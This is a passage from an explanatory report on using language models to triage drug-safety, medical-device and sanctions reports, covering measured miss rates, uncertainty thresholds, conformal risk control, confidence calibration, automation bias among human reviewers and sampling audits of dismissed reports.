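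In Zhou and Li's test, the same model received triage rules and 12 worked examples, and it put only one of the urgent or emergency messages in the two lower levels. The two tests also differ in their cases and answer options, but a company can't infer a model's miss rate from its name alone.

Small differences in spelling or capitalisation can also change a model's rating. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a small classifier that rates the urgency of messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. A single typing error changed the rating for 21.0% of inputs, and a change in capitalisation did so for 31.5%. The classifier had learned from text with a uniform style, and a large language model would probably be less sensitive.

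Bayizere's first set of training messages was created from English medical concepts using machine translation. A Kinyarwanda speaker found the sentences grammatical but too complete and too clinical for a real patient. Translated test reports could make a model look better than it is, since the Swedish models described earlier missed more serious cases in reports from consumers than in those from healthcare workers.

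### A label that contradicts the rule or the explanation

> Pump stopped and the alarm did not sound. No harm to the patient.
> Ward is using a spare.

A model might correctly explain that a pump fault that injured no one could kill a patient who depends on the pump, then label the complaint "no injury, not reportable". The model has all the facts, but it bases the label only on whether an injury occurred.

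In one test case, a patient had symptoms of early respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health described the danger in its explanation but advised the patient to wait, according to Digital Health Insights. Most of Qwen's misses in Huyut's sanctions test were the same kind of error.

In Harada's test, GPT-4o-mini had to fill in one field for what to do and another for when to do it. In many urgent cases it combined a mild action, such as self-care, with a time such as "now". Software could escalate every case in which the time field shows urgency, whatever the action. This would have caught many of the misses, but Harada does not report how often mild cases also received the answer "now", so the number of needless escalations is unknown.

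Models can also fail to change their decision when a decisive fact is added. Gökmen and colleagues wrote 20 pairs of cases that differed in one detail, such as a fever or a history of cancer. In six pairs, GPT-5.2 Instant responded wrongly to the detail, usually by failing to raise the urgency. A model may recognise the familiar complaint of a sore shoulder and give the added fever too little weight.

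Having the model check its own decision, an obvious remedy, can make matters worse. In one method from the security study, GPT-4.1 wrote and answered checking questions before settling on a decision. This changed 79 escalations to dismissals, and the number of attack alerts found fell from 121 to 67. With another form of self-review, most changes were from dismissal to escalation, and needless escalations rose from 8 to 65. In 74 of the 95 decisions changed by this second method, the model had retrieved no new record and had only reinterpreted the information it already had.

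### An answer that the software cannot read

> My husband took the whole box on purpose and is in intensive care.
> Could the tablets have damaged his liver?

A serious case can be dismissed even if the model never judged it to be routine. For example, if the model replies with a crisis helpline number instead of a label, a program that files every reply without the word "serious" as routine will dismiss the case.

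Unreadable answers are rare, but they may be more common for urgent reports. Harada planned 3,360 answers and left out 18 because they were missing or had the wrong format. All 18 were among the 1,440 answers planned for urgent cases, a rate of 1.25%. Harada does not explain why. If the 500 serious cases in the earlier example produced unreadable answers at that rate and the software dismissed them, the company would miss about six cases in addition to the model's 25.

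Tests often hide this risk because researchers drop unreadable answers before calculating the results. Zhou and Li dropped up to 2.7% of a model's answers, although in a separate simulation with two models they sent unreadable answers to a person. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar in many languages, used a stricter method. If a simple program could not find a "yes" or "no", a second model read the answer, which happened in fewer than 2% of cases. The researchers counted an empty answer as an error, so an empty answer to a faulty sentence was a miss. A triage test should also count an empty answer to a serious report as a miss if the software in use would dismiss that report.

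Software can also fail while its answers still look plausible. Bayizere found that the Kinyarwanda classifier would load normally without its tokenizer, the component that converts text into the units the model takes as input. The classifier could then no longer process the messages, but it still gave plausible probabilities that reflected only how common each category had been in training. In a queue where nearly all reports are routine, such a model would label every report routine. A company could detect this by regularly submitting a few reports it knows to be serious.

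### From patients' symptoms to written reports

Most of these tests measure how well a model judges how soon a patient should see a doctor, whereas a drug company has to decide whether an event meets the legal criteria, and the right answers can be opposite. Under Zhou and Li's labelling rules, a message about symptoms that have already gone away usually belongs in the lowest category, as does a question about the prospects of a relative who is already in hospital. For a drug company, a hospital stay caused by a medicine is a serious case even if the patient has recovered. A model that judges medical urgency very well could therefore miss many serious drug reactions.

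The answer keys are uncertain too. Bayizere examined a World Health Organization manual for the triage of sick children and found that it relies on signs that staff can see or feel. It counts a convulsion, for example, only if staff see it happen, not if a parent describes it. Bayizere found no established method validated for judging urgency from a patient's written words alone. Two researchers assigned Zhou and Li's labels, and no clinician reviewed them. Harada based the acceptable answers on published guidance, but no clinician had applied that guidance to the individual cases.

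Results for triage tools in primary care are less alarming. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2%, and none of its studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. The lowest rate may come from counting only harmful errors. Patients can also correct a tool's mistake by going to hospital when they get worse, whereas a dismissed safety report stays dismissed unless someone sends another or looks at it again.

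The security study is closer to a bank's work, because its model had to search records and could close an alert permanently. Empty searches and unreadable answers can also occur with any subject. But none of these tests gives a miss rate that a drug maker, device maker or bank could adopt.

Such a company could still test paired cases, as Gökmen and colleagues did. It could take 50 reports that its specialists agree are serious and that its model escalates, then make one change at a time, such as moving the mention of a hospital stay to an attachment, adding "probably nothing" or introducing a spelling mistake, and count how many escalations turn into dismissals. This would show which of these weaknesses its system has without requiring thousands of newly labelled reports, though it would not measure the overall miss rate.

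## What the model should do when it is uncertain

A model can be uncertain about a report because a fact is missing, because the rule does not settle the case, or because the judgement is hard even with all the facts. Each reason calls for a different response, but the model should never simply pick the likelier label.

### Missing facts, unclear rules and hard judgements

If a fact is missing, the model should ask for it. For example, a woman who reports that she fainted can usually say whether she was admitted to hospital. If no answer arrives by a set deadline, the report should go to a specialist, because silence does not mean that nothing happened. The report should also go to a specialist if the answer is "I don't know", because the fact is still missing. If the danger may be continuing, the model should ask and escalate at the same time.

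When the rule is unclear, as in the ambiguous cases of PSEBench, the hospital test described earlier, the model should send the report to someone with the authority to interpret the rule, because more facts will not help. It should attach a note explaining what the rule leaves unclear. That person can record the interpretation for later reports of the same kind.

When the facts are complete and the rule is clear, the remaining uncertainty is about a judgement, such as how likely a pump fault is to kill someone if it happens again. Only in this case is it enough to compare the model's estimate with a threshold based on how much harm a missed escalation would do.

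A confidence score can't show why the model is uncertain. The score could be 50% because the caller forgot to mention a hospital visit or because the rule doesn't cover the case.

Models differ in how well they separate these situations. In PSEBench, Han and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B asked a question in 86% of the cases with a missing fact, but often about the wrong thing. Its F1 score for identifying the missing fact was 25%, compared with 77% for GPT-5.5. When the rule was unclear, the most common error was to call the event reportable, which GPT-5 did in 72% of ambiguous cases. A specialist still sees the report, so the escalation isn't missed, but the specialist isn't told that the rule is unclear.

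A model can also stop asking too soon. In *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026), 11 models questioned simulated emergency patients whose answers came from real hospital records. Every model had obtained 53–54% of the facts the patient could give after six rounds of questions, and 58–68% after ten. Models that mixed specific questions with open ones tended to obtain more facts, although Zhu and colleagues do not claim that the open questions were the cause. It still seems sensible to finish with "Did anything else happen?", because a caller may then mention a hospital stay that nobody asked about.

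### When to decline to decide

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an item. Suppose every error costs 1 and every item handed to a person costs c. If a report has a probability p of being a serious case, the likelier label is wrong with a probability of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. The system should hand the report over when that probability is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes, which in triage becomes:

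- dismiss if p < c
- hand over if p is between c and 1 − c
- escalate if p > 1 − c

If c is 0.2, the model decides alone when its probability is below 20% or above 80%. It doesn't need an exact probability, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. If c is 0.5 or more, the model always decides alone, because even a guess between two equally likely labels is wrong only half the time.

Chow's rule in this form treats both errors as equally bad. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, extends it to unequal costs. Suppose a company has first-level reviewers who can check a report quickly, at a cost of c, and senior specialists who investigate urgent ones. Sending a report straight to the specialists wastes F if it is not a serious case, and missing a serious case costs L. The average cost is p × L for a dismissal, c for a quick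 check and (1 − p) × F for direct escalation, so the cheapest choice is to:

- dismiss if p < c/L
- escalate directly if p > 1 − c/F
- have someone check the report if p is between the two

Suppose a needless investigation counts as much as 20 quick checks and a miss as much as 1,000. The band then runs from 0.1% to 95%. Its lower limit is the earlier r/L threshold, with the quick check as the review. The band exists only if c is less than L × F ÷ (L + F), which is about 19.6 here, so there would be no band if a quick check counted as much as an investigation. Likewise, if the same specialist reads every report that the model does not dismiss, declining to decide differs from escalating only in the attached note.

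Hu's general formula also allows the cost of handing over a report to depend on whether the report is serious. This matters if serious reports have to wait for a quick check. If that delay does as much harm as 50 checks would cost, the lower limit rises only from 0.100% to 0.105%, but the upper limit falls from 95% to 27%. A report with a 30% chance of being serious should then go straight to a specialist.

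These limits depend on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The method in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) requires neither costs nor probabilities. It caps the share of each class that the system may hand over, then searches for two cut-offs that stay within those caps. A company would still need labelled serious cases to run this search.

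### Signals of uncertainty

Three signals indicate how uncertain a language model is: the probability it assigns to the word it outputs as a label, the confidence it states when asked (such as "90%"), and how often it gives the same answer over several runs on the same report.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared these signals on four text-sorting tasks, such as rating film reviews and matching products to searches. The table gives average results for Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model. The second column is the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss. The third is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

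| Signal | Correct answer ranked higher | Gap | Cost, relative to a label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of the label** | 62% | 28 | 1.0 |
| **Stated confidence** | 66% | 24 | 1.7 |
| **Agreement across four runs** | 57% | 30 | 4.0 |
| **Stated confidence, weighted by the probability of each digit** | 67% | 23 | 1.7 |

None of the signals is strong, and stated confidence also tends to cluster on a few values, which limits the choice of threshold. On one set of film reviews, the model used only eight different values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. When a person handled the 23.6% of answers with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest was 97.9%. Reaching 98% required handing over 39.7%, because there was no usable threshold in between. With the weighted version, 28.1% was enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated values clustered in the same way.

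In triage, tens of thousands of reports could share one of those eight values, and the company would have to review all of them or none. Whole percentages also cannot express a threshold of 0.1%. The two signals based on word probabilities avoid these problems, but many commercial services do not release the probabilities.

Running the model several times on the same report gives only a coarse measure of its uncertainty. If a model calls a report serious in 1% of its runs, there is a 96% chance that four runs will all call it routine. Comparing runs also won't reveal errors the model makes every time, such as treating "no patient harm" as a reason to close a pump complaint.

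*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model's word probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. A company that has checked one of these signals therefore has to test again before it switches to another. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state nearly full confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

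Training can improve calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that special training reduced the calibration error of a signal combining stated confidence with repeated runs from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those in the training data. On questions unlike those in the training data, the error fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, still larger than the error on familiar questions before training.

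All these tests measure confidence in the chosen label, but the triage rule needs the probability that a report is serious. If a model gives a report a 99% probability of being routine, the remaining 1% chance that it is serious is still ten times the 0.1% threshold. A company that reviewed only "low-confidence" dismissals would leave that report closed.

*ConfTriage* (2026) presents a system that assesses lung nodules and defers uncertain ones. It proves that the system's extra risk, compared with the best possible deferral rule of its type, is no greater than its average calibration error. But when serious cases are rare, that average can be tiny even if the model misses all of them.

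### Confidence when the model is badly wrong

*ELICITED* also tested whether a model's confidence falls when it makes a dangerous mistake. Each model read the same 1,013 completed conversations and scored each of five urgency levels, where level 1 is the most urgent. Zhu and colleagues took the highest score as the model's confidence. They counted an error as severe under-triage if the hospital had recorded level 1 or 2 and the model chose level 4 or 5.

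Most models that made at least ten severe errors were at least as confident in those errors as in their correct answers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two proprietary models tested, were less confident when they made a severe error. For the other models, sending low-confidence answers to a person would not have reliably caught the severe errors.

The better result is encouraging, but it concerns averages, so some of the two models' severe errors may still have come with high confidence. A company would need to know how many before relying on the signal. Both models also rated many patients less urgent than the hospital had (37% for GPT-5.6 and 41% for Claude Fable 5), mostly by smaller margins. The hospital may have been wrong in some of these cases. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits in which 32% of the recorded levels were wrong, mostly too urgent.

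Using only the highest of the five scores also discards useful information. Suppose a model gives 60% to level 4, 25% to level 3 and 15% to level 2. Level 4 scores highest, but the model's estimate of the chance that the patient is urgent is 15%, which is far too high to dismiss. Adding the scores for levels 1 and 2 would show that chance. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether this sum would have caught more of the severe errors.

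### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets the threshold from labelled cases, so the model's scores don't have to be calibrated. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any kind of error that cannot increase as a system becomes more cautious. Misses qualify, because lowering the threshold never turns an escalation into a dismissal. A company would proceed as follows:

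1. Collect n serious cases that resemble the ones the model will meet, and that nobody has used to train it or write its prompt.
2. Have the model score each case.
3. For each possible threshold, count the cases that score below it. These are the misses.
4. Choose the highest threshold that satisfies the formula below.
5. Escalate every new report that scores at or above this threshold.

The general formula is:

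n/(n + 1) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

R is the average loss on the n cases, B is the largest possible loss on one case, and α is the limit the company has chosen. For misses, R is the share of the cases missed and B is 1. With k misses, R equals k/n and the formula becomes:

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

Adding 1 means counting the next serious case as already missed. If that case comes from the same source as the others, it is no more likely than any of them to score among the lowest, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most α.

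For a limit of 1%, the company needs at least 99 serious cases, because 1/(n + 1) must be no more than 0.01 even if the model misses nothing. With fewer, no threshold satisfies the formula and the method escalates everything. With exactly 99, the threshold has to be low enough to catch all of them. With 199 the company can allow one miss, and with 500 it can allow four. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases. At a base rate of 0.5%, the company would have to label about 19,800 random reports to find 99 serious cases, which would take about 3,300 hours at ten minutes each.

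The earlier calculation required 299 serious cases without a miss to give 95% confidence that the miss rate was below 1%. Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits only the average miss rate across many companies that each draw their own cases and set their own threshold. If a single company sets its threshold at the lowest score among 99 cases, there is a 37% chance that its true miss rate is above 1% and a 5% chance that it is above 3%.

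The method's guarantee holds when old and new cases come from the same pool. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit the share of polyp tissue that a model overlooked in images of the gut. With a limit of 10% and 1,000 images for setting the threshold, the average share overlooked was 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

It is very important that all n cases are serious. Conformal prediction, a related method, often sets one threshold from cases of every kind. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect on lung-cancer patients, 22.8% of whom had the event the model was meant to predict. A guarantee that the model is right for 90% of all patients could hold even if it was wrong for 44% of those with the event. At a base rate of 0.5%, such a guarantee protects serious cases no better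 than high accuracy does.

In that study, correcting the model for the new base rate reduced the number of patients who needed human review, but some of the additional patients it cleared had the event. Setting a separate threshold for patients with the event avoided most of these errors, but it sent nearly everyone back to review because there were too few such patients to justify a less cautious threshold. Li, Liu and colleagues also used separate groups of patients to correct the base rate, set the threshold and test the result. A company that does the same needs more than 99 serious cases in total.

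### When the reports change

The guarantee depends on new serious cases being like the old ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how far it can weaken if they are not. For a loss of at most 1, the limit on expected misses rises from α to:

α + the sum of the distances between each old case's source and the new one's

The distance runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with nothing in common. If each of 99 old cases has a distance of 0.01, the sum is 0.99 and the limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to 100%. The actual miss rate may stay much lower, but the method no longer guarantees that.

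*ConformalGuard* (2026) measured this effect on e-mail. It used Enron e-mails to set a 1% limit on the share of legitimate messages that a classifier wrongly flags, then tested classifiers on a different collection. A classifier based on BERT, an older type of language model, wrongly flagged 2.1% of legitimate messages, while one based on Claude wrongly flagged 0.6%. A change of source therefore doesn't always push errors above the limit, but a company can't know in advance whether it will.

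If only the mix of reports changes, for example because a larger share comes from patients, a company can give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues provide a version of the method for this. Like the earlier correction for base rates, it cannot help with a new reaction that none of the old cases describes. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests watching for drift and resetting the threshold when necessary, which takes little work because it requires no retraining. In triage, the hard part is finding the new serious cases needed to reset it. After a faulty batch of medicine, the company may have only a handful, and until it has enough, it should send every report about that batch to a person.

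### Fixed safeguards

A system can avoid some mistakes without estimating probability. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) built checks for a model that translated Japanese drug-safety reports into English. One check compared the drug names in the original and the translation. If a name appeared in only one, the system would hold the report for correction, because a drug mix-up should never happen. The check relied on dictionaries, so it could miss a misspelt name.

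Another check measured how much a document differed from known safety reports. Hakim and colleagues suggest that a company could discard unusual documents automatically or flag them for review. Only flagging is safe in triage, because an unusual document may be a handwritten letter about a patient's death.

A triage system needs at least these safeguards:

- A person reads every report that mentions a death, whatever its score. The search has to include phrases such as "passed away".
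- Ordinary software compares dates and calculates deadlines.
- The model records its findings in separate fields, and software escalates any report whose dismissal contradicts them.
- A person reads any report for which the model's answer is empty, cut off or unreadable.

Huyut's sanctions test shows what these checks might involve. The three models assessed the dates correctly in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts, but a few lines of code can compare the dates without error. The models' decisions agreed with their findings in 98.6% to 100% of alerts, so a check for contradictions would add little work.

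Unreadable answers can send many more alerts to people. In a pilot, a fourth model, GLM-5.3, gave a readable decision for only 59% of alerts because its hidden reasoning used up the space for the answer, so Huyut dropped it. A bank that kept such a model and escalated the unreadable answers would send about two alerts in five to people for no good reason, so it should track how often answers are unreadable.

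### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a woman rings the maker of an infusion pump that her mother uses at home, and an employee types:

> Pump alarmed, patient taken to hospital, fine now.

The model runs the fixed checks first. The text is readable and does not mention a death, so the model can compare it with the legal tests. Under the device rule, a hospital visit alone does not make an injury serious, but treatment that prevented permanent harm does. "Fine now" doesn't rule out such treatment, since it may be why she is fine. The alarm could mean that the pump had failed, or that it was working properly and warning of an empty bag. If the pump failed and the infusion stopped, the malfunction may be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

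The rule is clear enough here, but the facts are missing. The model cannot look for similar complaints either, because it has no model or serial number, and it should record this as a gap instead of a clean history. It therefore asks the daughter whether the infusion stopped, which medicine was in the pump, what the hospital did, whether the pump is still in use, what number is on its label and whether anything else happened. Because the pump may still be running, the company gives her only until the end of the working day. She doesn't reply, so the complaint goes to a specialist with this note:

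> This complaint was escalated because key facts are missing and the caller did not reply by 5 p.m. The complaint as received was "Pump alarmed, patient taken to hospital, fine now." It is not known whether the infusion stopped, which medicine it was, what treatment the hospital gave, or whether the pump is still in use. If the treatment was to prevent permanent harm, this would be a serious injury. If the pump stopped, that could be a reportable malfunction even without an injury. Earlier complaints were not searched because there is no model or serial number. The first step is to ring the caller and find out whether anyone is still using the pump. The complaint was received on 3 March and, if it is reportable, the report is due by 2 April.

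The note does not describe the patient as unharmed, because nobody has established that. It also gives no percentage, because a percentage would look precise but depend almost entirely on the unknown facts.

If the daughter had replied that the pump stopped while delivering a drug that kept up her mother's blood pressure, the model should have escalated the complaint immediately. If she had replied that the hospital kept her mother overnight for observation but did not treat her, the specialist would need to decide whether observation counts as medical intervention, and the note should include that question.

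If the bag was simply empty and the mother went to hospital for a new one, the model would have the facts it needs to apply the threshold. Its estimate might well be below 0.1%. The maker would still have to keep the information that a qualified person used to decide against reporting, so a person may have to confirm even this dismissal.

### Does a cautious model escalate everything?

A model following this procedure could send nearly every report to a person, leaving the company with as much work as before and the added cost of the software. In the lung-cancer study, the safer threshold sent nearly all patients back to review.

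The objection can be tested by plotting misses against the number of reports people have to read, for every possible threshold. Li, Liu and colleagues plot this curve, counting both urgent flags and uncertain cases as human work. Otherwise a system could appear to save work by relabelling uncertain cases as urgent.

The table shows points on an invented curve for the company with 100,000 reports and 500 serious cases. It uses the same model as before, which missed 25 cases, and assumes that the scores of serious and ordinary reports follow two bell curves of equal width. The last column gives the number of extra reviews per additional serious case found, compared with the row above.

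| Serious cases missed | Reports sent to people | Extra reviews per additional case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,200 | |
| 50 | 5,400 | 64 |
| 25 | 10,400 | 200 |
| 11 | 18,500 | 580 |
| 5 | 27,800 | 1,550 |
| 1 | 48,300 | 5,100 |
| 0 | 100,000 | 52,000 |

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews, the company should lower the threshold until the model misses about 11 cases and people read about 18,500 of the 100,000 reports. Even if a miss is as bad as 10,000 reviews, the company does better by missing one case and reading about half of the reports than by reading them all. Reading everything was the better choice in the earlier comparison, where a miss was also as bad as 10,000 reviews, only because the model's threshold was too high. A cautious company should therefore escalate everything only if the model separates serious cases poorly or the company refuses to accept any misses.

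In Huyut's test, using the wider name search, which found more of the listed people, escalating every alert led to 177 needless escalations per 1,000 customers and no misses after the search. Gemma-4-31B made 0.6 needless escalations per 1,000 customers and missed 1.7% of the listed people who had triggered an alert. Escalating everything instead of using Gemma would take about 2,150 more reviews to find 19 more people, or 113 reviews each. A bank that considers one miss worse than 113 extra reviews should escalate everything in this test. But a real bank has far fewer listed customers, so finding each additional one would take many more reviews.

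The most important part of the curve is the hardest to measure, because a test with 100 serious cases is too small to distinguish a company that would miss five in 500 from one that would miss only one. Relying on the curve also means assuming that a lower threshold can catch any serious case with a reasonable amount of extra review. If a hospital stay is mentioned only in an attachment that never reached the model, the report looks like thousands of ordinary ones, and the company would have to review most of those to find it. Passing the attachment to the model would take much less work.

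## Human review and audits of dismissed reports

Specialists who read only escalated reports can correct needless escalations, but they cannot find the serious cases the model missed, because those are all among the dismissed reports. In the example with 100,000 reports, specialists read the 10,425 escalated reports, but the 25 missed serious cases are among the 89,575 dismissed ones.

A large drop in the model's sensitivity would be hard to detect from escalated reports alone. If sensitivity fell from 95% to 50%, the model would miss 250 serious cases instead of 25, and total escalations would fall only from 10,425 to 10,200. Specialists would confirm 250 serious cases instead of 475, but the same would happen if fewer serious events had occurred that year. Someone has to read dismissed reports to find out which explanation is correct.

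*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this difference for the US food assistance programme. In one version, staff reviewed only payments flagged by an AI system, and in the other they could also review unflagged ones. When the AI flagged every error it was assumed able to detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target in the first version and 27 in the second. When it flagged only 60% of those errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25, so reviewing unflagged payments made up for some of the AI's misses.

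### Three ways to involve people

An organisation can have people decide every report using the model's label as advice, read the escalations and a sample of the dismissals, or read only the escalations. The table applies these arrangements to the example, with a sample of 1,500 dismissals in the second.

| Arrangement | Reports people read | What happens to the 25 misses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
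| **A person decides every report** | 100,000 | A person sees all of them | The person may accept the model's label or stop paying attention |
| **Escalations and a sample** | 11,925 | People find a few and can estimate the rest | Most misses stay undiscovered |
| **Escalations only** | 10,425 | Nobody sees any of them | Nobody knows if the miss rate rises |

CIOMS's 2025 report on AI in drug safety borrows two terms from the European Commission. A "human in the loop" can intervene in every decision, while a "human on the loop" helps design the system and monitors how it runs. If a model dismisses 90% of a company's reports and staff read only the rest, the model decides alone on that 90%. The company may still say that it has a human in the loop, since a person approves everything it sends to the regulator.

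### Why people overlook rare cases

If people decide every report, they are likely to overlook the few serious ones because of the prevalence effect mentioned earlier. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that researchers have since found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

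*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that about three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease, a rate close to the one in the example. Serious cases are far rarer among the reports a model has dismissed, at one in 3,583, so someone reading those reports full-time would come across one about every 15 weeks. A better model would make them rarer still, and CIOMS warns that high-performing systems may need special monitoring for this reason.

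People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner or because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main cause of missing rare targets (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to help much. People miss targets more often when targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, such as making people wait before they answer or showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Asking people which item most resembled the target removed the effect but produced a false alarm in every image without a target.

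People in these experiments searched images, which is not the same task as reading complaints, so the size of the effect could be quite different for written reports. But boredom and the expectation of finding nothing would probably affect readers too.

### Deferring to the model's "not serious"

A reviewer who sees the model's label may also show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that this bias has led people in fields such as aviation to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that a system did not flag. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

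In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin diseases, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 (35%) of the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer.

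Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, a triage model that quotes "fine now" from a complaint as its reason for dismissal could mislead a reviewer in the same way, because the quotation is accurate.

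*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on wrongly reassuring advice. The researchers asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI system, which was not a language model, estimated how likely each of three causes was. The table shows the error rates for the predictions that the researchers marked as potentially harmful, nearly all of which were wrong.

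| | Needed treatment not given | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 31% | 40% |
| **AI shows its prediction** | 41% | 55% |
| **AI says it defers to the clinician** | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra omissions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could also have contributed. Omissions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among those who had, although the study was too small to test that difference properly.

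This result suggests that when a triage model declines to decide and sends a specialist a report marked only "uncertain", the specialist may take it less seriously than a report with no label. A note that names the missing facts, like the one in the infusion pump example, gives the specialist something to look into, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test such notes.

Other estimates of deference vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. By contrast, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that medical experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong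 AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue images, or about 7%.

The 7% looks reassuring mainly because its denominator includes all the assessments in which the AI was right. By the same method, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up a right answer for this reason in only 17 of 736 decisions (2.3%). A company needs the rate among cases the AI labeled wrongly to predict how many misses reviewers will catch.

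*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary practice that found no sign of physicians deferring to a chatbot. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not. This suggests that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot, but it does not show whether they noticed its mistakes.

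*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people over-relied on AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, though they helped when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. A company could therefore hide the model's label on a report until the reviewer has entered a decision, then send the report to a second reviewer if the two disagree.

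Even so, reviewing every dismissed report takes a lot of work for each wrongly dismissed case it finds. If specialists overlooked 41% of these cases, the rate for omissions in Jabbour and colleagues' study, they would find about 15 of the 25. Each case found would then take about 6,100 reviews, instead of the 3,583 calculated earlier for specialists who never make mistakes.

### Sampling the dismissals

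An audit of a random sample costs far less, but a small one will usually find nothing. If N reports were dismissed and k of them are misses, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one miss is approximately:

1 − (1 − n/N)^k

With 89,575 dismissals and 25 misses, a sample of 300 has an 8% chance of containing at least one miss. For a 95% chance, the company would have to read about 10,100 dismissals, which would take almost 1,700 hours at ten minutes each.

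Finding no serious cases in a sample of 300 dismissals is therefore very weak evidence. By the upper-bound formula used earlier for tests without errors, it cannot rule out that 1% of all dismissals are serious cases. That would be about 890 misses, more than the 500 serious cases the company received all year.

CIOMS accepts that a company may gradually reduce human checks as predefined indicators and expert review of sample outputs increase its confidence in a system. The size of those samples matters. If the company read 300 dismissals every quarter, it would have a 71% chance of going all year without finding any of the 25 serious cases the model missed.

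The company can find more misses by reading the dismissed reports most likely to be serious. Suppose a risk score places 20 of the 25 misses in the riskiest 5% of dismissals. The company checks 1,000 reports from that group and 500 from the rest, both chosen at random.

| Group | Dismissals | Misses | Checked | Misses found on average | Weight of each miss found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Riskiest 5%** | 4,479 | 20 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 4.479 |
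| **Other 95%** | 85,096 | 5 | 500 | 0.03 | 170.2 |

The audit will typically find four or five misses in the riskiest group, or one for every 224 reports read. The weight is the size of the group divided by the number checked. To estimate the total, the company multiplies the misses found in each group by that group's weight and adds the results:

estimated misses = 4.479 × (found in riskiest 5%) + 170.2 × (found in other 95%)

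If the audit finds four misses in the riskiest group and none in the larger group, the estimate is about 18. Over many such audits the estimates would average 25, but a single estimate can be far off. If the audit found one more miss, this time in the larger group, the estimate would rise to 188.

The company should therefore report the uncertainty for each group separately. In the riskiest group, finding four misses in 1,000 checks is compatible with a total of 6 to 42 misses. In the other group, finding none in 500 checks is still compatible with up to about 500. Checking 5,000 reports in that group without finding a miss would lower the limit to about 50.

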